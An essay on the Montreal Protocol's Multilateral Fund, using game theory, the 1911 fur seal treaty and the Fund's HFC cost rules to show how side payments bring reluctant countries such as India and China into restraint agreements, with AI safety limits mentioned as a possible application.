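# The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund and paying laggards to accept limits, from ozone to AI

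## Why pay a reluctant party to accept limits

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments limited those chemicals in a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 they agreed to add the Fund, which has covered poorer members' extra costs of complying since 1991. It is the best-known case of paying countries to join a treaty that restricts them. Payments might also persuade companies or states that trail the leaders in artificial intelligence (AI) to accept safety limits on developing or releasing AI systems. How likely that is depends on why payments worked for ozone and why they have sometimes failed elsewhere.

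Governments first worried about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and foams. Rich countries had a great deal to gain from a ban. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits and cost it $21 billion, according to *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, part of a study for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefit would have been $1,373 billion. On that estimate, other countries' participation was worth about $2,200 billion to the United States, roughly a hundred times the cost of its own cuts. Poorer countries had used few CFCs so far, but they expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators, and substitutes would cost them more. If they stayed outside the treaty,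 production could move to them, and the cuts in rich countries would achieve much less.

The Montreal Protocol is a restraint agreement: its members forgo an activity that profits each of them but endangers them all. A laggard is a party that trails the leaders in wealth or technology, or is slower to accept limits, and whose refusal would weaken the agreement. The term is not a criticism, since a laggard may have sound reasons for refusing. A laggard may also be free-riding, or benefiting from others' restraint or payments without contributing. A side payment is money or goods that others give a party so that it will accept an agreement it would otherwise refuse. The usual measure of how much to give is the incremental cost, which is what compliance costs a party beyond what it would have spent anyway, net of savings. If a refrigerator factory had to replace its machinery anyway, the incremental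 cost is the extra price of ozone-safe machinery minus any savings on running costs.

### The participation condition

Let c be what a country loses by accepting the limits, b the benefit it gets from its own participation, and s the side payment. Let t be the loss it avoids by not staying outside, for example because members restrict trade with non-members. The country joins if

b + s + t ≥ c

and the smallest payment that will bring it in is therefore

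s = c − b − t.

If a country has c = 30, b = 10 and t = 5, in any currency, the smallest sufficient payment is 15. If its participation brings the payers a gain of 100, they keep 85 after paying that minimum, and the two sides could settle on any payment between 15 and 100. At 15, the country is indifferent between joining and staying out, but it is 5 worse off than if nobody had proposed a treaty. A payment of 20 would remove that loss. A fund that covers the entire incremental cost pays 30, twice the minimum. One argument for doing so is that outsiders can estimate the cost of new machinery more easily than a government's private view of b.

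If five payers share the gain equally instead of acting as one, each stands to gain 20 and owes 3 towards the payment of 15. The table shows the result for any one payer, assuming that whoever pays covers the full 15.

| | The other four pay | The other four refuse |
|---|---|---|
| This payer contributes | 20 − 3 = 17 | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| This payer refuses | 20 | 0 |

Each would rather pay the whole 15 alone than see the deal collapse, but would prefer that the others pay. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. If the recipient's cost rises to 40, the smallest payment becomes 25, more than any single payer gains, and a lone contributor would lose 5. The game is now a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by refusing whatever the others do, even though each of the five would come out 15 ahead if they all paid. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*,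 treat environmental treaties as games of chicken, whereas the economist Scott Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, starts from the prisoners' dilemma. On these numbers, both can be right, depending on whether the payment exceeds what one payer gains.

### When payments enlarge an agreement

A surplus of 85 is not enough to secure a deal, because no authority can hold sovereign countries to it. A government may decline to join, or give notice and leave. Carraro and Siniscalco therefore require an agreement to be both profitable and stable. It is profitable if every member does better than it would with no cooperation. It is stable if no member would gain by leaving while the others stayed, and no outsider would gain by joining.

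An agreement can benefit all its members and still be unstable. Suppose that each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and that cutting q units costs the country q²/2. A country on its own cuts 1 unit. Members of an agreement among k countries consider the benefit to all k, so each cuts k units. With three members, each cuts 3 units at a cost of 4.5. If one leaves, it goes back to cutting 1, the remaining two cut 2 each, and the total for the three falls from 9 to 5. The country that leaves loses 4 in benefits and saves 4 in costs, so it gains nothing by leaving. With four members, a country that leaves loses 6 and saves 7.5, so the agreement is unstable. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) reports the same limit of three members for identical countries when each extra unit of pollution does equal harm.

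The three would gain by paying a fourth country to join, since it would need 1.5 and its entry would bring them a combined 7.5. But once each of the three had paid its 0.5, each would gain 2 by leaving while the others carried on. In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) showed more generally that payments members finance from their own gains can enlarge an agreement, even to include every country, but only if some form of commitment binds at least some countries to stay.

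Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, assumed that a group of "environmentally-conscious" countries could supply that commitment, and looked for the conditions under which the group could pay other, less concerned countries to join. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, criticized this line of work because better cooperation follows almost trivially if one assumes that some countries cooperate whatever their incentives. Carraro and Siniscalco had already conceded that such an agreement is only partially self-enforcing, though they added that countries that differ from one another need less commitment than similar ones.

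Barrett's article *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) examined those differences without assuming commitment. In his model, as Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge explain it, there are two types of country, and each country either pollutes or abates. When the types differ strongly, side payments sustain far more cooperation than an agreement without them could. The strong difference replaces the commitment assumed in the earlier work, because everyone can see that countries with little at stake will stay out of any treaty that does not pay them, so the others cannot wait for them to join free of charge. In the extreme case, a country that gains nothing from other countries' restraint has nothing to free-ride on, so it decides whether to join by comparing the payment with its cost of abating.

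Whether payments help also depends on how countries differ. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge let countries choose how much to emit and found that payments achieve little when countries differ only in the cost of cutting emissions. As membership grows, low-cost members become more tempted to leave, and the resources available to pay them do not keep pace. When countries differ in how much the pollution harms them, payments can sustain an agreement, and the greater the difference, the more countries it can include. Only one or two badly affected countries ever pay in their model, which is consistent with the difficulty larger groups have in sharing a bill. These results are stylised, and the simulations that the two economists review suggest that much depends on the payment rule and the data. But the later *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) allowed for any pattern of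 differences in costs and benefits and also concluded that differences can help cooperation.

Ozone looks like a case of strong difference between countries, but payments still left a problem to solve. Barrett argued in 1999 that where countries must enforce an agreement through threats they would really carry out, side payments by themselves have almost no effect on what it can achieve. In the Montreal Protocol, he wrote, they mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay poor countries. The American figures support him on the first half of this, since the United States stood to gain from its own cuts even if no other country followed. The FAO study goes further and infers that the treaty may have achieved little beyond what countries would have done anyway. That seems plausible for rich countries' own cuts, but much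 less so for countries that had little to gain and a growing market for refrigerators.

### The fur seal treaty of 1911

Governments were paying for restraint long before anyone worried about CFCs. Northern fur seals breed on a few islands, including the American Pribilofs and the Russian Commander Islands, and spend much of their time on the high seas. Hunters on land could pick out young males and spare the females, but hunting at sea was far more wasteful. *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the US ocean agency NOAA, notes that shooting a nursing female killed three seals: the mother, her pup ashore and the one she was carrying.

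The United States tried cheaper remedies first. It declared the eastern Bering Sea closed to foreign sealers, but an arbitration tribunal rejected its claims to jurisdiction. The tribunal's rules for protecting the herd failed, and sealing at sea increased, according to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration*. *North Pacific Sealing Convention* recounts that in 1897 the United States forbade its own citizens to hunt seals at sea and invited Britain, Japan and Russia to a conference. Britain, which acted for Canada, stayed away. The other three agreed to a ban, but it could not take effect unless Britain joined, and Britain refused, according to the University of Oregon's notes on the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*.

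All four powers settled in July 1911 by signing the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* (University of Oregon copy). They banned sealing at sea north of the thirtieth parallel, except by aboriginal hunters in canoes, and closed their ports to sealing vessels. In return, the United States and Russia each promised Canada and Japan 15 per cent apiece of the skins taken on their islands every year. Japan, which had its own herd on Robben Island, owed 10 per cent to each of the other three. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, and would recover the money by keeping some of their skins. It guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in a year when it allowed no commercial killing, unless the herd fell below 100,000.

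The participation condition fits the bargain well. Canadian and Japanese sealers gave up their income from the open sea (c), and Canada at least had no breeding herd of its own to protect, so b was small. The share of skins was s. The import ban supplied t, since none of the four countries would admit skins from these herds without an official mark showing they had been lawfully taken on land. The ban also shut out sealers from any fifth country, and Barrett, in *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, counts deterring newcomers among five ingredients of the treaty's success.

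Paying in shares also gave Canada and Japan a reason to want the ban to last. Congress stopped American sealing for five years in 1912 and the herd regenerated, NOAA reports, which raised the future value of a 15 per cent share. The ban lasted until Japan withdrew in October 1940, according to the UK Parliament's record of the *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia* (1911). Caldwell, writing in 1984 and quoted in the FAO study, thought one could plausibly argue that no other international conservation agreement negotiated before 1970 had made a significant difference to fisheries and wildlife. But the case was easy in some ways, because it involved only four parties and one species, and officials could count the animals on the beach.

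### Six conditions

The participation condition, the models and the seal treaty suggest six conditions under which a side payment has a fair chance of buying restraint. These conditions have not been formally proved, but they serve as a checklist for comparing cases as different as refrigerants, nuclear weapons and AI.

1. The payer gains more than the recipient loses. Otherwise no price suits both. Among many countries even this is too weak, because the gains must also cover what members could get by leaving and free-riding.

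2. The cost is bounded, and outsiders can estimate it. A recipient knows its own cost better than the payers do and has every reason to inflate it. If the country in the example persuaded them that its cost was 60 instead of 30, it would collect 45 instead of 15. Libecap (2013), in *Addressing Global Environmental Externalities*, argues that agreement becomes less likely as such gaps in information widen. An open-ended cost is worse still, since the payers cannot know what they are taking on.

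3. Outsiders can observe compliance. The United States, Japan and Russia each undertook to patrol the waters around their herds, and officials marked the lawful skins. Without some equivalent the payers are buying a promise. Libecap expects fewer agreements where parties foresee violations, which is what one would expect of anybody asked to pay in advance for something they cannot inspect.

4. Money follows performance. Once a recipient has banked its 15, staying in costs it 30 and brings only 10, plus the avoided loss of 5, so it does better to leave. Instalments deal with this, but they expose the recipient to payers who stop paying. The risk is real: Finus noted a large backlog of payments under the Montreal Protocol and the Convention on Biological Diversity. It is more serious where restraint shifts power between the parties, as when a state gives up a nuclear weapons programme.

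5. Staying outside is costly. Every unit added to t takes a unit off the smallest sufficient payment, and a country that loses by waiting has less reason to hold out for a better offer. The threat has to be believable, though, and trade restrictions usually hurt the countries that impose them as well. Barrett thinks that those in the Montreal Protocol were credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members.

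6. Payment does not reward new harm or new claimants. If the money rises with the amount of harm, a recipient can earn more by doing more of it. And if anyone who takes up the harmful activity qualifies, the claims grow while the original gain does not. A gain of 100 covers six recipients at 15 each, but not seven.

An obvious objection is that this approach rewards bad behaviour, because countries that cut early must pay those that delayed. Some theoretical work supports this worry. Hoel and Schneider (1997), whose model Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge describe, found that the prospect of a payment weakens a country's incentive to join. When the largest stable agreement left some countries out, payments made it smaller. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge reply that this result depends critically on how the model represents social pressure to join. Even so, a country may have reason to hold out.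 One with b = 35 and c = 30 would join for nothing, but if the payers cannot see its b, it can claim to value the treaty at 10 and wait for a payment of 15.

The best reply distinguishes that country from one that really would lose by joining. Barrett holds that sanctions are acceptable against free-riders, but that it may not be fair to force cuts on a country with no interest in protecting the environment. In the worked example, a penalty of 20 would bring the country in without payment, but would leave it 20 worse off than if there had been no treaty, for the sake of others who gain 100. Compensation removes that grievance, and Barrett argues that in the Montreal Protocol it helped to make the threat of trade sanctions "fair". The sealing dispute gives a practical reason to pay, since the United States spent years trying to save the herd without paying anyone, and hunting at sea continued.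 None of this justifies paying a party that starts or expands a harmful activity in order to be paid for stopping.

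## How India and China were brought into the ozone treaty

### The terms of 1987

Governments first acted formally on ozone in 1985, when they promised in the Vienna Convention to cooperate on research and take "appropriate" but unspecified measures. British scientists then reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1999.

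Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year postpone each cut by ten years. In the meantime, the country could increase its use as long as it stayed below that ceiling. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre notes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) that governments also acknowledged these countries' need for money and technology but did not specify how to meet it.

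The per-person ceiling would have let China, with about 1.1 billion people, use some 330,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. World production in the early 1970s was around 900,000 tonnes a year. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four kept to the rules. So even if every country had joined on the 1987 terms, the treaty could still have failed to protect the ozone layer.

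Some developing countries accepted those terms without waiting for a better offer. Mexico, which made CFCs, was the first country to ratify, in March 1988. India and China refused. In the late 1980s they used only a small fraction of all ozone-depleting chemicals, but they had over a third of the world's people and were investing in production. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four.

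### What India and China wanted

Both governments insisted that industrialized countries pay all the incremental costs of giving up the chemicals. They had a strong argument from fairness. In 1987, rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88 per cent of the CFCs, more than twenty times as much per person as the rest of the world. India and China had not caused the problem, and they were being asked to forgo cheap refrigeration just as their people were beginning to afford it.

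Both countries had some concern for the ozone layer. Pfluger quotes a spokesman for China's environment agency, who said that the Chinese would suffer most from its loss because they made up a fifth of humanity, but added that China would go on producing the chemicals because the call for modernization was "so irresistible". In terms of the participation condition, China would gain something from its own restraint (b), but less than the restraint would cost (c).

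China's aims differed somewhat from India's. It mainly wanted to keep the transition away from ozone-depleting chemicals from slowing its growth. Some of its industries, including refrigeration, earned a lot from exports and needed to keep up with changes in technology abroad. Its environment agency was short of money and influence, and stood to gain both by administering foreign grants. Chinese scientists had pressed the issue early enough for the government to send observers to an international working group in 1986.

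The treaty had few allies in India. Two-thirds of the country's users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and officials did not know how to find them all, let alone convert them to substitutes. The environment ministry saw the task as costly and unpopular, and scientists preferred to spend their limited resources on local pollution. Pfluger also describes a fear of "green imperialism", in which India might give up chemicals it could make itself and come to depend on substitutes that only foreign companies could supply. Officials were especially wary of transitional substitutes, which India would have to replace within a few decades. Money would not remove that worry, so India also demanded the technology, which many of the companies that owned it were reluctant to hand over.

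### The fund and the American objection

China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund at a 1989 conference in London. He wanted industrialized countries to pay for all of it and supply the more expensive substitutes for free. Over the next year, China and India became more insistent.

The United States at first opposed any new fund. According to DeSombre, it feared that paying developing countries to phase out CFCs would set a precedent, making it harder to refuse the much larger sums they might request for climate change. This fear was reasonable, and it influenced the text that governments eventually adopted.

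A month before governments met in London, the executive director of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) proposed a compromise. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) set out a three-year interim arrangement, starting in January 1991, to cover "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries that qualified under Article 5. At the London meeting of 27 to 29 June 1990, governments wrote the same phrase into the treaty, as UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* records.

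The new Article 10 created the Multilateral Fund and obliged the parties to meet those agreed costs with money additional to other aid. Because the costs must be agreed, a country cannot set the amount by itself. Rich countries contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its members' dues. If consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither payers nor recipients can outvote the other.

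Two passages limited what the paying countries were committing to. In the preamble, governments recorded that the amount of money needed was "predictable", which closely matches the wording of the second of the six conditions. In the last paragraph of Article 10, they stated that the arrangement was "without prejudice" to whatever they might decide on other environmental issues. This no-precedent clause did not work for long. DeSombre found that every major global environmental agreement since then had included a provision for aid to cover developing countries' incremental costs.

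India's demand for technology led to a separate article, 10A. It requires each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that transfers happen quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". This is weaker than Pfluger's description of it as a requirement to transfer the best available substitutes. Governments did not own most of the patents, so they could promise to take steps but could not guarantee the transfers.

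### A promise that depends on payment

Negotiators also rewrote Article 5, whose fifth paragraph states that developing countries' capacity to fulfil their obligations "will depend upon" the effective delivery of money and technology. Under the next two paragraphs, a developing country that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the help has fallen short may notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties must consider the case at their next meeting and decide what to do. In the meantime, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against that country.

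The fourth of the six conditions is that funding should depend on the recipient's performance. These paragraphs of the London text protect the recipient by also making its performance depend on funding. The arrangement left legal questions open. Duval, writing in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal*, asked whether a country that fails to pay its contribution is in breach of the treaty, and what developing countries could do to force it to pay.

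The link also gave recipients something to bargain with later. In 1999, as governments prepared to negotiate the Fund's next budget, Malaysia warned that without extra money it would give up CFCs later than planned. The payers could not easily tell whether such warnings reflected real hardship or were attempts to get more money.

A more serious flaw in Article 5 was how it set the baseline for cuts. For the original chemicals, a developing country's baseline would be its average consumption in 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. Using more in those years could therefore raise the level at which its consumption would freeze in 1999. The country could also expect the Fund to help convert whatever capacity it had built by then. DeSombre concludes that the major producers had every incentive to expand during the 1990s, and that some did. This part of the bargain did not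 meet the sixth condition, that payment should not reward new harm.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

The treaty had included a second inducement from the beginning, Article 4's restrictions on trade with countries that have not joined. Under the version governments agreed to in London, these restrictions tighten in stages.

From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) from non-members. From 1 January 1993, they also had to stop exporting these chemicals to non-members, so a non-member with no factories of its own would lose its supply from members.

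The restrictions extended to manufactured goods. Members were to list products that contained the chemicals by January 1992, and those that did not object to the list had to ban imports of these products from non-members within a year of the list taking effect. By January 1994, members were to decide whether they could also ban imports from non-members of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. They also agreed to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals.

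A non-member could be exempted from all the bans on trade in chemicals and products if it supplied data and a meeting of the parties found that it was complying fully with the limits. A member that had not accepted the limits on a newly added chemical was treated as a non-member for that chemical, so a country that joined under the 1987 terms would lose trade if it ignored later additions.

### Money or trade?

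DeSombre argues that the effect of the treaty's trade restrictions depended on whether a country made its own CFCs. For a country that only bought them, joining was the obvious way to keep its supply. A ban on exports mattered much less to countries that produced them, as India and China did. Several producers outside the treaty could have formed a separate trading bloc, supplying one another and everyone else who stayed out. She infers from India and China's initial refusal to join that trade restrictions alone were not enough, and she credits the Fund with making universal participation possible.

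In the notation of the first section, the loss a country avoided by joining, t, was large for a country without factories but small for India or China, so a payment s had to make up the difference. Paying a few large producers to join also increased the pressure on many small countries, because each producer that joined left outsiders with fewer suppliers and more to lose by staying out. The *Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*, published in 2024 by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of the chemicals in the treaty's early days, which suggests that there were few suppliers to win over.

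The dates on which governments joined are a rough test. The figures below were counted from UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2008), the official record.

| Period | Length | New parties | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 1988 to the close of the London meeting | 27 months | 58 | 2.1 |
| July 1990 to September 1992 | 27 months | 26 | 1.0 |
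| October 1992 to March 1993 | 6 months | 27 | 4.5 |
| April to December 1993 | 9 months | 19 | 2.1 |

Membership grew more slowly after the fund was agreed in June 1990, which suggests that most governments had not been holding out for money. Roughly half of the 58 early parties were developing countries that joined before there was a fund, although some may have expected one. Membership grew fastest in the six months around 1 January 1993, the date from which members had to stop exporting to non-members. Many of the countries that joined then were small, such as Barbados, Niger and Jamaica, and were more plausibly worried about losing imports than about losing a large grant.

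This suggests but does not prove that the trade ban was responsible. The London Amendment did not enter into force until August 1992, and governments made the Fund permanent later that year, so a country that doubted the money would come would have joined at about the same time. The keenest countries also tend to join any treaty first, which would explain a slowdown after 1990 without either inducement. A few of the later parties were new states, such as Slovenia and the Czech Republic, that inherited commitments from the countries they had belonged to.

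China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Each accepted the London Amendment on the same day, so both joined the version of the treaty that included the Fund. Pfluger writes that the two signed a day apart in June 1990, and DeSombre writes that China joined immediately, but the official dates show that China waited about a year after the London meeting and India about two. India's longer delay fits Pfluger's broader account, in which India remained reluctant even after London. DeSombre also counts Brazil among the countries that the Fund brought in, but Brazil joined in March 1990, three months before the London meeting, and accepted the amendment in 1992.

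South Korea did things in a different order. It joined the Protocol in February 1992, ten months before the export ban, but did not accept the London Amendment until December. By then, the ban was due to extend in August 1993 to the chemicals added in London, for any country that had not accepted limits on them. This sequence suggests that the government cared more about trade than about grants, as one might expect of a country that depended on exporting manufactured goods. But the dates cannot establish a motive, and the case for trade pressure should not rest on South Korea alone.

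Differences between industries in China are perhaps better evidence. Refrigerator exporters had a commercial reason to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals, since they wanted to keep selling to countries in the treaty. Foam makers sold mostly at home and felt no such pressure. Pfluger, drawing on research by Zhao and Ortolano, reports that the Fund's money motivated these smaller domestic industries. Because export markets and the Fund's money influenced different firms, it is difficult to attribute China's decision to either one alone.

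Most writers on the subject credit both side payments and trade restrictions, but disagree about how much each mattered. Pfluger considers side payments the dominant factor for India and China, but doubts that other treaties could repeat the result without also making a credible threat of sanctions. The Stimson Center regards the trade restrictions as a significant incentive in their own right. In Barrett's view, compensation justified the threat of restrictions. DeSombre, citing the chief American negotiator in 1987, Richard Benedick, reports that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only developing countries with heavy CFC use that had joined when talks on the Fund began. That supports the view that a grace period and a threat had not been enough to bring in most such countries.

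DeSombre was more cautious about what the Fund had achieved after that. She and Joanne Kauffman had called the Fund a "partial success story" in the title of a 1996 study, and in 2000 she still considered it an open question whether the large producers would stop using the chemicals, and at what price.

The evidence suggests that money and the trade ban influenced different countries. Money, along with the promise of technology, was probably necessary to bring in India and China, which could make their own ozone-depleting chemicals and had refused to join without funding. The trade ban probably did more to bring in small importing countries, but it would have been much weaker if India and China had stayed outside the treaty and sold to them.

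### Substitutes and the chemical companies

In a rival explanation, both inducements mattered less because cheap substitutes for CFCs were already available, the companies that made the substitutes stood to profit from a ban, and countries gave up little by joining.

DeSombre rejects the first part. DuPont, the major American CFC manufacturer, introduced other propellants for spray cans in the 1970s but stopped looking for further substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s. It resumed research only in 1986, after governments had adopted the Vienna Convention and begun to negotiate limits. That year the industry's lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, concluded that fully satisfactory alternatives would not become available "in the foreseeable future". DeSombre found no sign that companies were bluffing to discourage regulation while secretly developing substitutes. Competitively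 priced substitutes for use in electronics and food packaging appeared in 1988, after the Protocol, and others followed in the early 1990s. She thinks the prospect of regulation led companies to develop them, by guaranteeing a market to whoever invented them.

The claim about profit is better supported. American companies expected strict rules at home whatever happened abroad, and they wanted foreign competitors to face the same costs. DuPont and the Alliance both supported international regulation during the negotiations. A US tax then made ozone-depleting chemicals steadily less attractive. It rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990, adjusted for how much ozone each chemical destroys, to $5.35 by 1995, when many of the chemicals cost three times what they would have without it. The Fund also spends much of its money on equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in rich countries, which gave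 those companies a reason to support it.

National self-interest also favoured action, since the United States stood to gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if it acted alone, a judgement the legal scholar Cass Sunstein shares. These reasons help to explain why rich countries wanted a treaty and were willing to pay for others to join it.

The chemical companies' interest in selling CFC substitutes does not explain why India joined. Many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. This was a business opportunity for DuPont, but a small Indian workshop that barely made a profit had reason to fear bankruptcy, and the extra money would go to foreign suppliers on whom Indian officials did not want to depend. The price difference was part of the incremental cost that India wanted someone else to pay.

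## How the Multilateral Fund pays for compliance

In London, governments promised to meet "all agreed incremental costs" but did not work out what a particular refrigerator factory or foam workshop should receive. The Multilateral Fund's governing committee and staff have since turned that phrase into a long set of rules on which costs count, how much the Fund will pay for each kilogram of a chemical that a factory gives up, and what a country must do before it receives each instalment.

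### From donor to factory

Governments agree on the Fund's budget every three years, in a process called replenishment. They start with an estimate of developing countries' needs by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the treaty's expert advisers. According to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), the budget was between $450 million and $573 million in every period from 1994 to 2023. It rose to $965 million for 2024–2026, but $429 million of that was carried over from the previous period.

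The UN scale sets each rich country's share of the bill, up to a cap of 22 per cent. A fixed formula avoids most of the haggling expected in a game of chicken, but it cannot force anyone to pay. ICF Consulting's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004), an outside review that governments requested, found that donors had paid over 92 per cent of the undisputed contributions for 1991 to 2003. Twenty of the 51 donors still owed money, some because the Fund's treasurer had not sent them a request.

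A donor can pay in cash or in promissory notes, which are written promises to pay that the Fund cashes as it needs the money. A donor can also run projects itself and subtract their cost from what it owes. ICF Consulting found that these options made donors slightly more punctual, but the Fund earned no interest on the notes.

An Executive Committee of seven donor and seven recipient governments decides how to spend the money, so recipients help to set the rules for their own grants. In 2025 its members included China and Togo as well as the United States and Japan, according to the Multilateral Fund's annual report to governments (2025). When the committee cannot reach consensus, the double majority agreed in London requires at least ten of the fourteen votes, with four or more from each group. Four members of either group can therefore block a proposal, such as a grant that donors think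 is inflated or a rule that recipients think is too harsh.

Four international agencies carry out most of the projects. By July 2025 the Committee had approved about $1.2 billion for projects run by the World Bank, a little under $1 billion each for the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the UN Development Programme, and $465 million for UNEP. The agencies also receive fees, as do donors that run their own projects. These fees make up about 10.5 per cent of all the money approved.

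Each recipient government has a national ozone office that reports on the country's use of the chemicals and works with the agencies on its projects. By 2004 the Fund had paid for such offices in 131 countries. ICF International's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) rated this support as the most effective spending outside the factories. It gave each government a few officials whose job was compliance, which mattered in countries like India, where the treaty had few supporters.

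### Which costs count

In December 2024, after discussions that began in 2017, the Committee agreed on cost rules for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Many factories adopted these gases because they do not harm the ozone layer. But HFCs warm the climate, and governments agreed to limit them in the 2016 Kigali Amendment.

A factory that uses HFCs can claim for new equipment, training, patents and royalties, the safe handling of flammable or toxic gases and, for a limited time, the extra running costs of a substitute. The Fund subtracts any savings. A factory that makes HFCs can claim for lost profits, compensation for its workers and the cost of dismantling the plant.

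The Committee then limits the claim. It excludes any capacity that a company installed after a cut-off date and the share of the business that belongs to owners in rich countries. It also sets a ceiling in dollars per kilogram, which it calls a cost-effectiveness threshold. For factories above a minimum size, the ceiling is $13.76 for household refrigerators, $16.50 for commercial refrigeration and $9.00 for polyurethane foam. These ceilings include standard allowances for running costs of $5.75, $5.50 and $5.20 respectively.

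### An illustrative factory conversion

Suppose a company makes household refrigerators in a country whose cut-off date is 1 January 2020. It uses 50 tonnes of HFCs a year, 40 on an old production line and 10 on a line it opened in 2022. A company in a rich country owns a quarter of the business. The factory and its costs are invented, but the cut-off date and dollar limits are real.

The new line is too recent to qualify, so the claim covers 40 tonnes, or 40,000 kilograms. New equipment for the old line costs $500,000, but the company was about to spend $80,000 replacing a worn-out machine anyway. Parts for the new refrigerators cost an extra $9.25 for each kilogram of HFC replaced, while cheaper refrigerant saves $2.25, so running costs rise by $7.00 per kilogram. The example assumes the Fund covers one year of this increase.

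| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extra equipment cost | $500,000 − $80,000 | $420,000 |
| Training and technical help | | $30,000 |
| Extra running costs, at the $5.75 limit | $5.75 × 40,000 | $230,000 |
| Claim before the ceiling | | $680,000 |
| Ceiling for household refrigerators | $13.76 × 40,000 | $550,400 |
| Deduction for foreign ownership | 25% of $550,400 | −$137,600 |
| **Grant to the factory** | | **$412,800** |

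The Fund would also pay a fee to the agency that manages the project. At TEAP's planning average of 9.6 per cent, the fee would be about $39,600, bringing the Fund's total cost to roughly $452,400.

Converting the old line actually costs the company $730,000, because its running costs rise by $7.00 per kilogram, not $5.75. The grant covers 57 per cent of that, and the company must also pay to convert the new line itself. In the first section's terms, the payment s can be less than the cost c and still be enough for the country, if the country values the ozone layer or the climate and would lose by staying outside the treaty. The factory owner may still be worse off and has little reason to convert unless the government requires it. This is why ICF International's advice that a strong policy framework must come before a phase-out makes sense.

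Smaller firms get more per kilogram because they spread the cost of new equipment over less production. A commercial refrigeration firm that uses 15 tonnes or less can claim 32 per cent above the usual ceiling for its sector, or $21.78 per kilogram. A foam maker that uses 20 tonnes or less can claim 40 per cent above the ceiling for foam, or $12.60 per kilogram. To stop larger firms from claiming these rates, the Committee counts all of a company's HFC use, not just the use on the line it wants to convert. It also does not treat a firm as small if a multinational owns any part of it.

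### New factories and second conversions

The 1990 bargain rewarded countries for expanding, a flaw that cut-off dates address. For most developing countries, the HFC cut-off is 1 January 2020, the first day of the three years (2020 to 2022) that determine their baseline. For ten others, including India and Saudi Arabia, it is 1 January 2024, the start of a later baseline period. A factory built during a country's baseline years can still raise the level from which the country must cut, but it gets no grant.

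But governments set these dates in 2016, so a company in most developing countries had more than three years to build a new HFC line and still qualify, and an Indian company had more than seven. The rule meets the sixth condition, that payment should not reward new harm, only for factories built after the cut-off.

The Fund can also pay the same factory twice. Companies it paid to move from CFCs to HFCs are now eligible for help in giving up HFCs. So are companies that adopted strongly warming HFCs after the Kigali Amendment, under plans the Committee had already approved. Indian officials feared in the 1980s that transitional substitutes would mean converting twice, though the Fund now bears part of the cost. Refusing these companies would be hard to defend, since many followed the treaty as it then stood. But the original bargain became more expensive for donors when governments added HFCs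 to the treaty.

Countries with very hot climates can get exemptions for some uses of HFCs. They cannot claim money for the exempt amounts while the exemption lasts, so the Fund does not pay for cuts they have not made.

### From single projects to national agreements

If the Fund paid only to convert factories one at a time, a government could accept a grant for one factory while another expanded, and the country would use as much of the chemical as before. Under a multi-year agreement, a government instead promises the Committee that it will reduce national consumption on an agreed schedule, and it receives the money in instalments, which the Fund calls tranches. China agreed to close its CFC factories under an agreement of this kind.

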